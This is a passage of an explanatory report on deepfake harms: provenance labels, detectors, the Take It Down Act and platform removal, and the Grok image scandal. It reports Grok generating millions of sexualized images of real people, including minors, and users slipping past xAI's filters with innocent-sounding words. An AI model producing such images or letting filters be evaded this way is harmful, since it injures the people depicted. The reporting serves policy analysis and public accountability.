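A platform that cloaked every upload would spare users the wait, but it still couldn't cloak copies elsewhere. If millions of people relied on the same cloak, an attacker who found a way to remove it could use that method on all their pictures.

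## Do provenance labels and detectors reach the viewer?

Provenance labels require no action from the person shown in a fake, which is a large advantage over cloaking. But a C2PA record reaches the viewer only if the maker of the camera or generator attaches it, each service that handles the file preserves it, and the platform shows it. A company can join the C2PA coalition without doing any of this.

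### Members, generators and cameras

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, and it published the first full version of its standard in January 2022. C2PA's news page lists the large companies that joined later: Twitter in May 2021, Sony in March 2022, Google in February 2024, OpenAI in May 2024, and Meta and Amazon in September 2024. TikTok moved from general member to steering committee member in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) expects it to help guide the standard's technical development.

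In February 2026 the coalition counted more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" with live applications of Content Credentials. That count is probably too high, because *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026) gives the same figure for membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, whose members don't need a working product. IPTC, the news industry's standards body for photo metadata, describes the initiative in its *C2PA FAQs* as a community that Adobe founded in 2019 to promote provenance technology. C2PA has tested products separately since 2025, and Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) reports that only those that pass can now produce signatures that count as trusted.

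Developers of image generators have done the most to attach records. By May 2024 OpenAI was attaching them to pictures from its DALL-E model, according to Fortune (2024), and TikTok was starting to label uploads that carried records from other companies' tools. Google now attaches them more consistently than it did in 2025. Meta is the main exception. In March 2026, eighteen months after it joined the steering committee, it did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its generator. It instead marks them with an older, unsigned metadata field that anyone can edit.

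Progress on cameras and phones has been slower. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a 2026 Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, lists recent models from Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon that support the standard. Sony added the first camcorder in July 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. Support varies by device, however. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo by default, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only pictures made or edited with AI, according to Wondrasek. Nikon added signing to its Z6 III in August 2025, then suspended it and revoked all the certificates because of a security flaw. It had not restored the service by early 2026.

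A photographer whose camera signs its images also needs editing software that preserves the provenance record. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) reports that the makers of Photo Mechanic, a program for editing photo metadata, were still developing this feature in February 2026 and had set no release date.

### Records on published news photos

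News organizations have a strong reason to prove that their pictures are real, and some have begun to do so. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025, which IPTC calls a world first for a news provider. IPTC also reports that at an October 2026 meeting in Tokyo, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year.

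These broadcasters are unusual. Wondrasek says fewer than 1% of news images and videos carry C2PA data, a figure he attributes to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. He doesn't say how it was calculated, but a direct count supports it for photos. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) checks the pictures on major news sites every month. On November 1, 2026, it examined 7,350 images from 477 publishers and found C2PA records on 0.54% of them, about 40 images.

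IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives more detail on the July count, which found records on 15 of 6,845 images. OpenAI had signed six of them, identifying those pictures as coming from an AI company's tool. IPTC had signed four, and four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. Adobe and the design service Canva had signed the rest. None carried a camera maker's signature. This fits a complaint made a year earlier in PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), that the companies behind the standard had neglected real photographs because they were so busy marking AI pictures.

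Some photos may have had provenance records that somebody later removed. In September 2026, 89.3% of the news photos IPTC sampled had no embedded metadata, not even a photographer's name, according to its *About Metawatch* (2026). An earlier study by another organization put the share at 80% in 2018. Publishers strip metadata, and so do the delivery networks that resize their pictures. IPTC usually can't tell from a published page whether a record was lost or never existed. It also samples only the main photo of each article, which is the one most likely to arrive from a news agency with its metadata intact, so the share without metadata may be higher across all news photos.

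### Two audits of social platforms

ChannelX (2026) reports that TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion videos as AI-made by July 2026. Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC* reported an earlier count of 1.3 billion. TikTok uses Content Credentials (C2PA records), creators' disclosures and its detection software to label videos, so the total doesn't show how many labels came from Content Credentials. It also doesn't show how many AI videos have no label.

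Testing whether labels reach viewers requires posting pictures known to be AI-made and seeing what happens. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has done this twice. For its March 2026 article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. IPTC (2026) then used the results to work out which kinds of metadata some of the platforms seemed to read.

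| Platform | Share labeled | What it recognized or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognized everything from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's content |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognized OpenAI's and Meta's marks, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognized everything from OpenAI, but missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognized some of Meta's images and seemed not to read C2PA records |

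LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but failed on different generators. LinkedIn reads C2PA records but not the older field that Meta uses. Pinterest reads both, but its software could not interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google attaches. Google and OpenAI both follow the C2PA standard but use different versions, so they can get different results on the same platform. IPTC recommends that generators attach both kinds of metadata, which would be an easy way to improve these scores.

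Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, covered 516 posts on the same five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled only 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tool. By March every platform except Instagram had improved. The simple average of the five March rates is about 46%, though this isn't strictly comparable with the October total because the number of posts may have differed between platforms.

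Even the March audit was a fairly easy test for the platforms, because the pictures came from three of the best-known AI companies and the reporter had no reason to hide their origin. A scammer can choose a generator that adds no marks, or take a screenshot, which can remove them. So the March results probably overstate how often a platform would label a scammer's picture.

Another weakness is that a platform can read a provenance record without displaying it, which leaves viewers no better informed than if there were no record. Young and colleagues made a picture with Microsoft's generator, which attached a record, and showed how the picture appeared on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the C2PA icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting the picture chose to add one. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead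 the C2PA effort, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

### What a missing record means

Few real photos carry provenance records, so a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. At present it may even be slight evidence that the picture is real. Suppose 1% of the pictures on a platform are fakes. Suppose also that 0.5% of the real photos carry a record, compared with 30% of the fakes, whose makers used a mainstream generator and left the record in place. A picture without a record then has about a 0.7% chance of being fake, slightly below the 1% chance before anyone checked. If every faker strips the record, the chance stays at about 1%.

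Even with wider adoption, a missing record would be weak evidence that a picture is fake. If 90% of real photos carried a record and no fake did, a picture without one would still have only about a 9% chance of being fake. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more suspicious of such pictures as records spread, and they worry about people who film human rights abuses without equipment that attaches a record. A government wanting to dismiss their footage could point to the missing record.

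Even a valid provenance record can't show that a picture's caption is true. *Holding the Line*, a Princeton publication on verification, gives the example of a photo of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. An investigator might establish that the photo is genuine and still not know whether the missile was Iranian.

Young and colleagues also examined how much a platform could learn by combining methods. They assumed that a generator had signed a record, added a watermark and stored a fingerprint, then listed what a checking tool might find after various attacks and errors. Of 60 combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence about the picture's origin. In 16, the record was still attached and matched the file, and in the other four, a watermark led to a stored record that matched it exactly. These counts don't show what share of pictures would pass, because some combinations are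 far more common than others. Young and colleagues expect most files to provide no usable result until C2PA is more widely used.

They recommend that platforms show the public only high-confidence results, because weaker ones are easy to abuse. For example, someone could discredit a genuine photo of a politician by altering a patch of grass with an AI tool, so that the whole picture gets a crude "AI" label. A good display would show which part had changed. But under this policy many AI pictures would go unlabeled, including screenshots whose watermark was still detectable.

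### How detectors perform on current material

Detectors work without an attached record, so they could fill some of these gaps. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on images and video if the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. They also cite research in which ready-made detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult pictures, meaning that over 30% of the pictures they flagged were flagged wrongly. Real pictures with only one AI-altered area are harder to identify than fully generated ones. Fake audio is harder too, because voices, languages and recording quality vary so much.

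Detectors can become much less accurate when someone tries to evade them. In other studies that Young and colleagues cite, some detectors caught fewer than 70% of deepfakes under sophisticated attacks, and in some cases fewer than 30%. Developers can respond by training a detector on such attacks, which in one Microsoft experiment reduced an attack's success rate from 41% to 2%. But the training covers only the methods the developer thought to include.

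Evading a deepfake detector no longer takes much skill. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested leading research detectors on fake faces that general-purpose AI systems had retouched when simply asked for a more natural picture. The detectors failed on the retouched faces, although commercial face-recognition services still matched them to the same person. Commercial chatbots posed a greater threat than open-weight models because they were open to anyone and produced more realistic pictures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that older collections of fakes have largely shaped the detectors in this field, so a platform with newer private software might do better. Still, an offender who retouches a fake only to make it look better may defeat a detector without meaning to.

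As an earlier example showed, even a fairly accurate detector makes mostly wrong flags when AI-made pictures are rare, and harmful fakes are rarer still. The share of its flags that are right is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*w*)

where *r* is the share of uploads that are fake, *t* is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *w* is the share of other uploads that it wrongly flags. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

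- It correctly flags 950 fakes and misses 50.
- It wrongly flags 49,950 of the other 999,000 uploads.
- It makes 50,900 flags in all, of which 950, or 1.9%, are right.

If a reviewer needed one minute for each flag, checking them all would take almost 850 hours. Labeling every flagged upload without review would mislabel 49,950 posts. For even half of its flags to be right, the detector would have to cut the share of genuine uploads it flags from 5% to about 0.1% while still catching as many fakes. If retouching lowered the share of fakes it caught from 95% to 30%, only 0.6% of its flags would be right.

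The same detector is far more useful on pictures that somebody has already reported. If half of 1,000 reported pictures are fake, it correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 25, so 95% of its flags are right. This supports using detectors to help trained reviewers rather than to label everything automatically. Young and colleagues also warn that when detectors are used automatically, people will trust a very good one most, so its rare misses will do the most damage.

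Ordinary viewers have little access to good detectors. Young and colleagues advise companies to give access only to trusted partners, because an attacker who can query a detector freely can learn how to beat it. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for only six, and fooled all but one. Fact-checkers have to upload a picture by hand to each AI company's checking system, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the EU's new code on marking AI content will have to offer a free connection that lets other software do this automatically.

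### Whether viewers notice and believe labels

Viewers still have to notice a label once it appears. Wondrasek writes that very few users interact with Content Credentials even where platforms display them, but he gives no figures. The design probably discourages them, since they have to click on C2PA's small icon to learn anything. Young and colleagues also found that platforms differ widely in how prominently they show provenance and how much detail they give.

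Labels can also be vague. EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* quotes the text behind Instagram's "AI info" badge, which tells viewers that a post "may have been modified with AI." That wording fits both a portrait with one blemish removed and a video of an event that never happened. Instagram has since added a tag for accounts that post AI content, but creators decide whether to use it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, said in March 2026 that Meta needed to do more to help users distinguish real content from fake.

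Most of the direct evidence on viewers concerns genuine news. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues found that showing C2PA labels alongside images increased trust in news platforms. The BBC's *Does provenance build trust?* reports weaker results. In a trial with 1,200 people who chose to take part, 83% said they trusted the media more after seeing Content Credentials. But the BBC's other quantitative research found a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some increases, including among people who didn't use the BBC. People who volunteer to try a feature probably like the idea already, so the neutral finding deserves more weight than the 83%.

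These studies give publishers some reason to sign their photos. They are weaker evidence about generative misuse, where a label works only if people trust the picture less and then act on their doubt. Unreplug, an AI-written blog hostile to C2PA, quotes a Nature study as finding that "transparency warnings seem insufficient to prevent harm from AI-generated deepfakes". The blog is a weak source, but the conclusion is plausible, because a viewer can accept that a video is fake and still think a little worse of the person in it.

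Patchy labeling may also lead users who often see "AI" labels to assume that a picture without one is real. On TikTok in March 2026, that assumption would have been wrong for about two-thirds of Indicator's test posts. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist whom IPTC quotes from the audit, warned that incomplete labeling could affect trust online in unexpected ways.

The losses at each step multiply. As an invented example, suppose mainstream generators make 60% of the scam pictures on a platform, and half of those still carry a readable mark when the scammer uploads them. The platform labels 67% of the marked pictures, and a quarter of viewers notice the label. Then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.25 = 5% of views of scam pictures come with a warning that the viewer notices. A law that made platforms label every marked picture would be worth having, but with these numbers it would raise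 that share only to 7.5%.

### Which harms a label can reduce

A label can help against a scam, because the harm depends on a false belief, but only if the victim sees it before paying. It would do little about a cloned voice on the phone, because an ordinary call has no place to display a label. Labels could also help an artist if a seller passes off an AI imitation as the artist's work, but not if the buyer knows that AI made the picture and prefers it because it is cheaper.

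Some fakes hurt people without deceiving anyone. In January 2026, Indicator described "digital desecrations", deepfakes that mock people who have died tragically, including videos of Renée Good. Such a video can distress her family even if no viewer believes it, and an "AI" label would give them no new information.

Sexual deepfakes mostly belong in the same group. If some of the girl's classmates think the picture is a real nude, a label could help her by correcting them. But every classmate who opens the picture still sees a realistic nude image of her that she never agreed to, and the boy who made it may have already told them it was fake. A label could even make the platform look worse to her, since it would show that the company had recognized the picture as AI-made and left it up.

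Young and colleagues considered 14 kinds of risk, including nonconsensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, extortion and phishing. According to an internal Microsoft analysis, none of the three methods (provenance, watermarks and fingerprints) was expected to do much to reduce the eventual harm from some of these. The report doesn't identify which risks, but it is hard to see how informing viewers could do much about nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

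Provenance data may be more useful to this girl if the platform acts on it before anyone sees the picture. A platform could hold back an upload that contains nudity and carries an AI mark until someone has checked that the person shown consented. Fakes are much more common among such uploads than among uploads in general, so the base-rate problem would be smaller. Investigators could also use a provenance record to learn which tool made a picture, then ask the tool's operator which account was used. Both uses require the app to have marked its output, and a nudifier's operator has a strong incentive not to mark it.

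## Does removal on request relieve the victim?

If no mark or check stops the classmate's upload, the girl's main remedy is to ask the platform to delete it. American platforms used to answer such requests largely as they pleased. Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has entitled her to a quick response, but she first has to find the picture and request its removal.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

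According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the removal rule applies to public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' posts, and to any site that regularly publishes intimate images without consent. It does not apply to email, internet access providers or sites that mainly offer their own material, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

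The girl, or someone she authorizes, has to send a written request. Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a valid request contains:

1. a physical or electronic signature
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture isn't consensual, with any relevant details
4. contact information

The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. By the same deadline, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". What counts as reasonable is still uncertain, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide. A cropped copy isn't identical in the ordinary sense, although the matching software described earlier could often recognize it. The act doesn't expressly require platforms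 to block later uploads. The FTC only advises them to consider using fingerprints for this, so if the boy posts the picture again, the girl may have to send a new request.

The rule covers fewer pictures than many victims would expect. It applies only to nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake of the girl in a bikini would fall outside it. It may not even cover deepfakes. The act's criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal rule mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out of the removal rule on purpose. But the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which favors the FTC's view that the rule covers both. A platform might also raise Section 230 as a defense, because the act doesn't explain how the two laws interact.

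### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, of their duties. Later that month, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifiers, saying they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. In the letters, the FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the act by making the images, so a nudifier could resolve this complaint by adding a working form and still produce fakes.

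Some large platforms were not fully ready either. On the day the rule took effect, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found no option for deepfakes in Snap's reporting menus and no reporting option at all on Roblox, which promised to add one that day. Tinder had an option that mentioned deepfakes, but users had to choose "I have a safety or privacy concern" to see it.

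A victim whose request goes unanswered for 48 hours can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. RAINN's *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) welcomes the site as a direct way for survivors to hold platforms accountable. But the FTC tells consumers that only platforms can remove the images. It uses complaints to decide whom to investigate, which may help later victims more than the person complaining.

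The agency was still explaining the complaint process to consumers in late September. By early December it did not appear to have brought a case under the removal rule or published any complaint totals, so nobody outside the companies can say how often they meet the deadline.

### What happened when researchers reported fakes

*Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) examined how social networks, forums and pornographic sites let victims report intimate images, including deepfakes. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), a team led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan measured what happened after a report was sent. The team made 50 realistic nude images of people who didn't exist, posted them on X, and reported 25 as nonconsensual nudity under X's own policy and 25 as copyright infringement.

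The University of Michigan School of Information reports that X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others during the three-week study. The difference is far too large to be chance. Under American copyright law, a platform risks liability if it ignores a valid notice, but in 2024 no federal law required X to act on a report of nonconsensual nudity. The experiment covered one platform and its results are now dated, but it supports setting a deadline for removal, with a penalty for platforms that miss it. Copyright is an unreliable substitute because if a friend took the girl's holiday photo, the friend probably owns the copyright.

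A deadline of 48 hours may still be too long for a picture that spreads quickly. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a year of removal times for five large platforms, taken from a database that EU law requires, and simulated how illegal posts spread. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people exposed, but removal after the delays measured on the platforms did not.

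Suppose half of a picture's eventual views come in the first 12 hours, half of the remaining views in the next 12, and so on. Removal after 6 hours prevents 71% of the views, and removal after 48 hours prevents 6%. If the girl finds out a day late and the platform then takes the full 48 hours, removal prevents less than 2%. Removal helps much more when the picture would otherwise stay online for years and a future employer could find it.

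Many sites that specialize in such pictures may not respond to removal requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three forums after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in the spring of 2025. Within a week of the vote, MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake site, also shut down after losing a key supplier. The researchers used trends in other kinds of pornography on each forum to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Actual activity was at or above the estimate on all three forums, and the researchers saw no evidence that any of them was taking pictures down.

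The study's data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before the removal rule applied, so they can't show whether the rule works. Activity on one forum had also begun to rise before either event. Still, two of the three forums each held more deepfake or related posts than MrDeepfakes had. A victim whose picture moves to a site like these may have a right to removal that nobody will honor.

### Britain and the European Union

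Britain also has a 48-hour rule, according to Shultz and colleagues, but it doesn't rely on victims' requests alone. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that the Online Safety Act also requires services to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate images shared without consent. The regulator, Ofcom, counts links to such images as well as the images themselves, which matters on forums where users post links to files stored elsewhere.

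The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must handle the notice in a timely way, but the law sets no fixed deadline. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit after a report | 48 hours | 48 hours | No fixed limit |
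| Duty before anyone reports | None under the Take It Down Act | Proportionate preventive measures | Risk assessment and reduction, for the largest services only |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The EU also gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organizations that regulators recognize as experts in illegal content. These flaggers could take over much of a victim's work, but *There is literally zero funding* (2026), whose title quotes one of the flaggers interviewed, describes several obstacles. One participant's organization reported content it was certain was illegal, but platforms replied that the content didn't violate their terms of service. Another participant found platforms slow to delete accounts that specialized in linking to illegal content elsewhere.

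Published figures don't show whether the EU's system works better for ordinary users. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares platforms' own reports with the EU's database. Snapchat and LinkedIn recorded far more notice-based removals in the database than in their reports, while Pinterest and YouTube recorded fewer. Some of the counts differed by more than a factor of ten. Truong and colleagues used the same database, so the delays they measured may also be unreliable. The advantage of fast removal in their simulation doesn't depend on that data.

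### Agora's search for members of the European Parliament

Politicians have staff and lawyers, so it should be easier for them than for a schoolgirl to get pictures removed. Between September 26 and 30, 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 domains known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photos of women. They used custom Google search engines and sorted the results without downloading any sexual material. They found results for 50 members. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

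Most of the 50 were not shown in a fake that was still online.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A live manipulated sexual image of the member | 8 |
| A "gateway" page with the member's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier | 22 |
| A live page under the member's name, raw material for a fake, or a forum request | 11 |
| A search result whose content nobody can now find | 37 |
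| A search result from a domain that authorities had taken down | 26 |

The rows add up to 104 because the same member can appear in several. All eight members in the first row are women, about one in 35 of the women in the parliament. The fourth row is the weakest evidence of abuse, because some of those pages may only have used a politician's name to attract visitors. But a search by name can't find fakes posted without a name or shared in private chats, so the true number of members shown in fakes may be well above eight.

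The last two rows together cover 46 members, so only four of the 50 had no leftover search results. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June, but nearly four months later, searches for ten members' names still returned results from it. Searches for ten members also returned results from domains that New York prosecutors had seized more recently. The pictures on those sites were gone, but anyone who searched for one of these politicians could still see her name listed on a pornographic site. EU data protection law gives her a right to have such results erased, but Shultz and colleagues point out that this right works for only one web address and one person at a time.

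### The work that stays with the girl

The American deadline starts only when the girl sends her request, so she first has to learn that the picture exists. A friend may tell her, or she may find the picture by searching for her name if the boy included it. If he posted it in a group chat she doesn't belong to, she needs somebody in the chat to tell her where it is.

The law makes proving the victim's case fairly easy. She has to sign a statement, but she doesn't have to show that the picture is fake or who made it. She does have to be identifiable, which is simple when the fake includes her real face. It is harder when someone has cropped the face out or a model has drawn a girl who only resembles her. Mai and colleagues found no official guidance on how close the resemblance has to be. Federal law can treat an AI-made sexual image of a real child as child sexual abuse material, so to keep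 evidence, she is safer writing down the web address than saving a copy.

She then has to report the picture to each platform separately. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) notes that this takes time and can retraumatize victims because they have to look for the material on every site. The FTC wants platforms to give each request a tracking number and to make reporting easy for people without an account. A parent can send the requests for her, but then the parent has to deal with the picture.

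After the platforms delete the picture, the victim has to keep watching for new copies indefinitely, because her classmates may have saved it.

### What shared fingerprints can take over

Shared databases of image fingerprints can reduce this work by letting one submission replace several reports. StopNCII, run by a British charity, is for adults, and the girl would use the similar American service for minors mentioned earlier. Either service passes the picture's fingerprint to participating platforms. Someone whose ex-partner is threatening to publish a picture can also use these services before it is posted, when there is nothing yet to report.

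Suppose the picture could appear on eight platforms, each report takes the girl half an hour, and checking each platform for new copies takes five minutes a week. Over a year, she would spend 4 hours on reports and about 35 on checking. If five of the platforms used the database and submitting the fingerprint took half an hour, she would spend 2 hours on reporting and 13 on checking. That cuts her work from about 39 hours to 15, but most of what remains is still checking for copies.

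Fingerprint matching no longer helps the victim if the classmate makes a second fake, because it can't recognize the new picture and she has to start again. She also needs a copy of the fake to calculate the fingerprint, and she may have seen it only on a friend's phone. The sites most likely to host such pictures have the least reason to take part. Some people also hesitate to use fingerprints because they fear that someone could link the fingerprints back to their intimate pictures.

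Platforms could save victims more work by sharing fingerprints themselves. When one platform accepts a removal request, it could pass the fingerprint to the database, so that the girl's first report would also protect her elsewhere. In its guidance, the FTC asks platforms to consider doing this, but the act doesn't require it.

### False reports and mistaken removals

Making removal quick and easy for victims also makes it easier to suppress lawful pictures. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that sharing intimate images without consent causes serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". President Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

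The penalties do push platforms towards removal. Let *v* be what a platform gains by keeping a post, *p* the chance that the request is valid and *f* the chance that the FTC penalizes it for wrongly keeping the post. Keeping it is profitable only if

*v* > *p* × *f* × $53,088

If the post is worth $1 to the platform and the FTC penalizes only one failure in a thousand, the platform gains by removing any picture with more than about a 2% chance of being a valid case. A mistaken removal costs it almost nothing, because the act protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CyberScoop that the fines encourage platforms to "take anything that comes down the complaint line".

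No reliable count of mistaken removals under the Take It Down Act seems to exist yet, so the best evidence comes from copyright. In 2016 the legal scholars Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found that nearly 30% of a large sample of copyright removal requests raised clear questions about their validity. The rate may be lower under the act, which requires a person's signature on each request, because software sent most of the requests in that sample. The Michigan experiment also gives critics some support. X removed all 25 AI-made nudes reported for copyright infringement, even though the claims were open to doubt because American copyright law generally doesn't protect pictures without a human author.

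Supporters of the rule can reply that it covers only intimate images, a much smaller category than copyrighted works. A platform can restore a lawful picture after a week, but classmates who have seen a fake will still remember it. The act also penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply", which should leave room to reject an implausible request. The FTC seems to expect some refusals, since it asks platforms to explain why they haven't removed a picture. These replies are strong for most social networks, where few lawful posts show nudity. They are weaker for adult performers, because their income depends on such pictures and a rival or former partner could easily file false reports against them.

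The EU has no fixed deadline, but it protects the people who post. A platform must explain a removal to the user and offer an appeal, and it must temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send unfounded ones. The American act requires none of this. Congress could keep the 48-hour limit and add these protections. Platforms would hide a reported picture first and delete it only after the person who posted it had a chance to object. An adult performer could get a lawful picture back this way. The classmate would gain nothing by objecting, because a sixteen-year-old can't legally consent to such a picture.

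## Do duties on developers reach the tools that do the harm?

A victim can ask for a fake to be removed only after it exists. A duty on developers could stop anyone from making it, but only if a regulator or court can find the developer and get the tool changed. xAI is easy to find, and it can change Grok because it runs Grok on its own servers. A nudifier's operator may be anonymous and profits from the misuse. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody controls all the copies.

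### What Grok let people do

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a detailed official account of the Grok episode. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. Users could talk to the Grok chatbot privately, either inside X or on its own app and website. They could also tag its public account, @Grok, under someone's post, and it would reply publicly in the same thread.

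@Grok began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July, xAI switched to a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a face recognizable after an edit. That is as useful for making a sexual deepfake as for changing the background of a portrait. On December 23 and 24, the companies added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button would have let the classmate edit the girl's photo without saving it first.

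xAI told the commissioner that it already filtered requests and finished pictures, partly by looking for words such as "child". Users got around the filters with innocent-sounding words like "paint" and "floss". The company had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not those of @Grok, on the theory that the account was only another way to reach existing functions. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok published what it made. xAI's assessment also rated occasional sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk and didn't consider what would happen if large numbers of people tried to make them.

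On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million between that day and January 8, about 14 times as many.

### How researchers estimated the number of images

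The Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million @Grok posts, or about 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. It ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted 3 million sexualized images on X over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group found that 12,995 images (65%) in a random sample of 20,000 were sexualized, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall.

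With a sample this large, chance could shift the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is rougher because it rests on only 101 images, each standing for about 231 others. The true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every picture correctly.

Definitions affect the count much more than sampling error does. The center counted men as well as women and included people in swimwear or underwear. It also cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its count would therefore include a bikini picture that a woman requested of herself and a picture of a person who doesn't exist, though neither is a sexual deepfake. Even if only a quarter of the images in the Times's total showed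 real women who hadn't agreed, that would be 450,000 in nine days.

Both totals also leave out whatever people made privately. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down harmful images from its own app and website.

Other counts are broadly consistent with these. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over one day. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with the Times's estimated average of 200,000.

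### The restrictions and what later tests found

xAI and X started investigating on December 28. The main technical restrictions followed more than ten days later.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| January 8 | @Grok stops answering requests for sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, and only paying X users can have it make images |
| January 14 | xAI applies the same block to the chatbot inside X and to Grok's own app and website |
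| By June | xAI limits image-making for non-paying users of the app and website, and improves its detection of children and of requests to remove or alter clothing |

On X itself, sexualized output fell quickly. The commissioner cites a later AI Forensics sample in which close to 10% of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing by January 13 or 14. X told the commissioner in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had dropped by about half, but didn't give the starting number.

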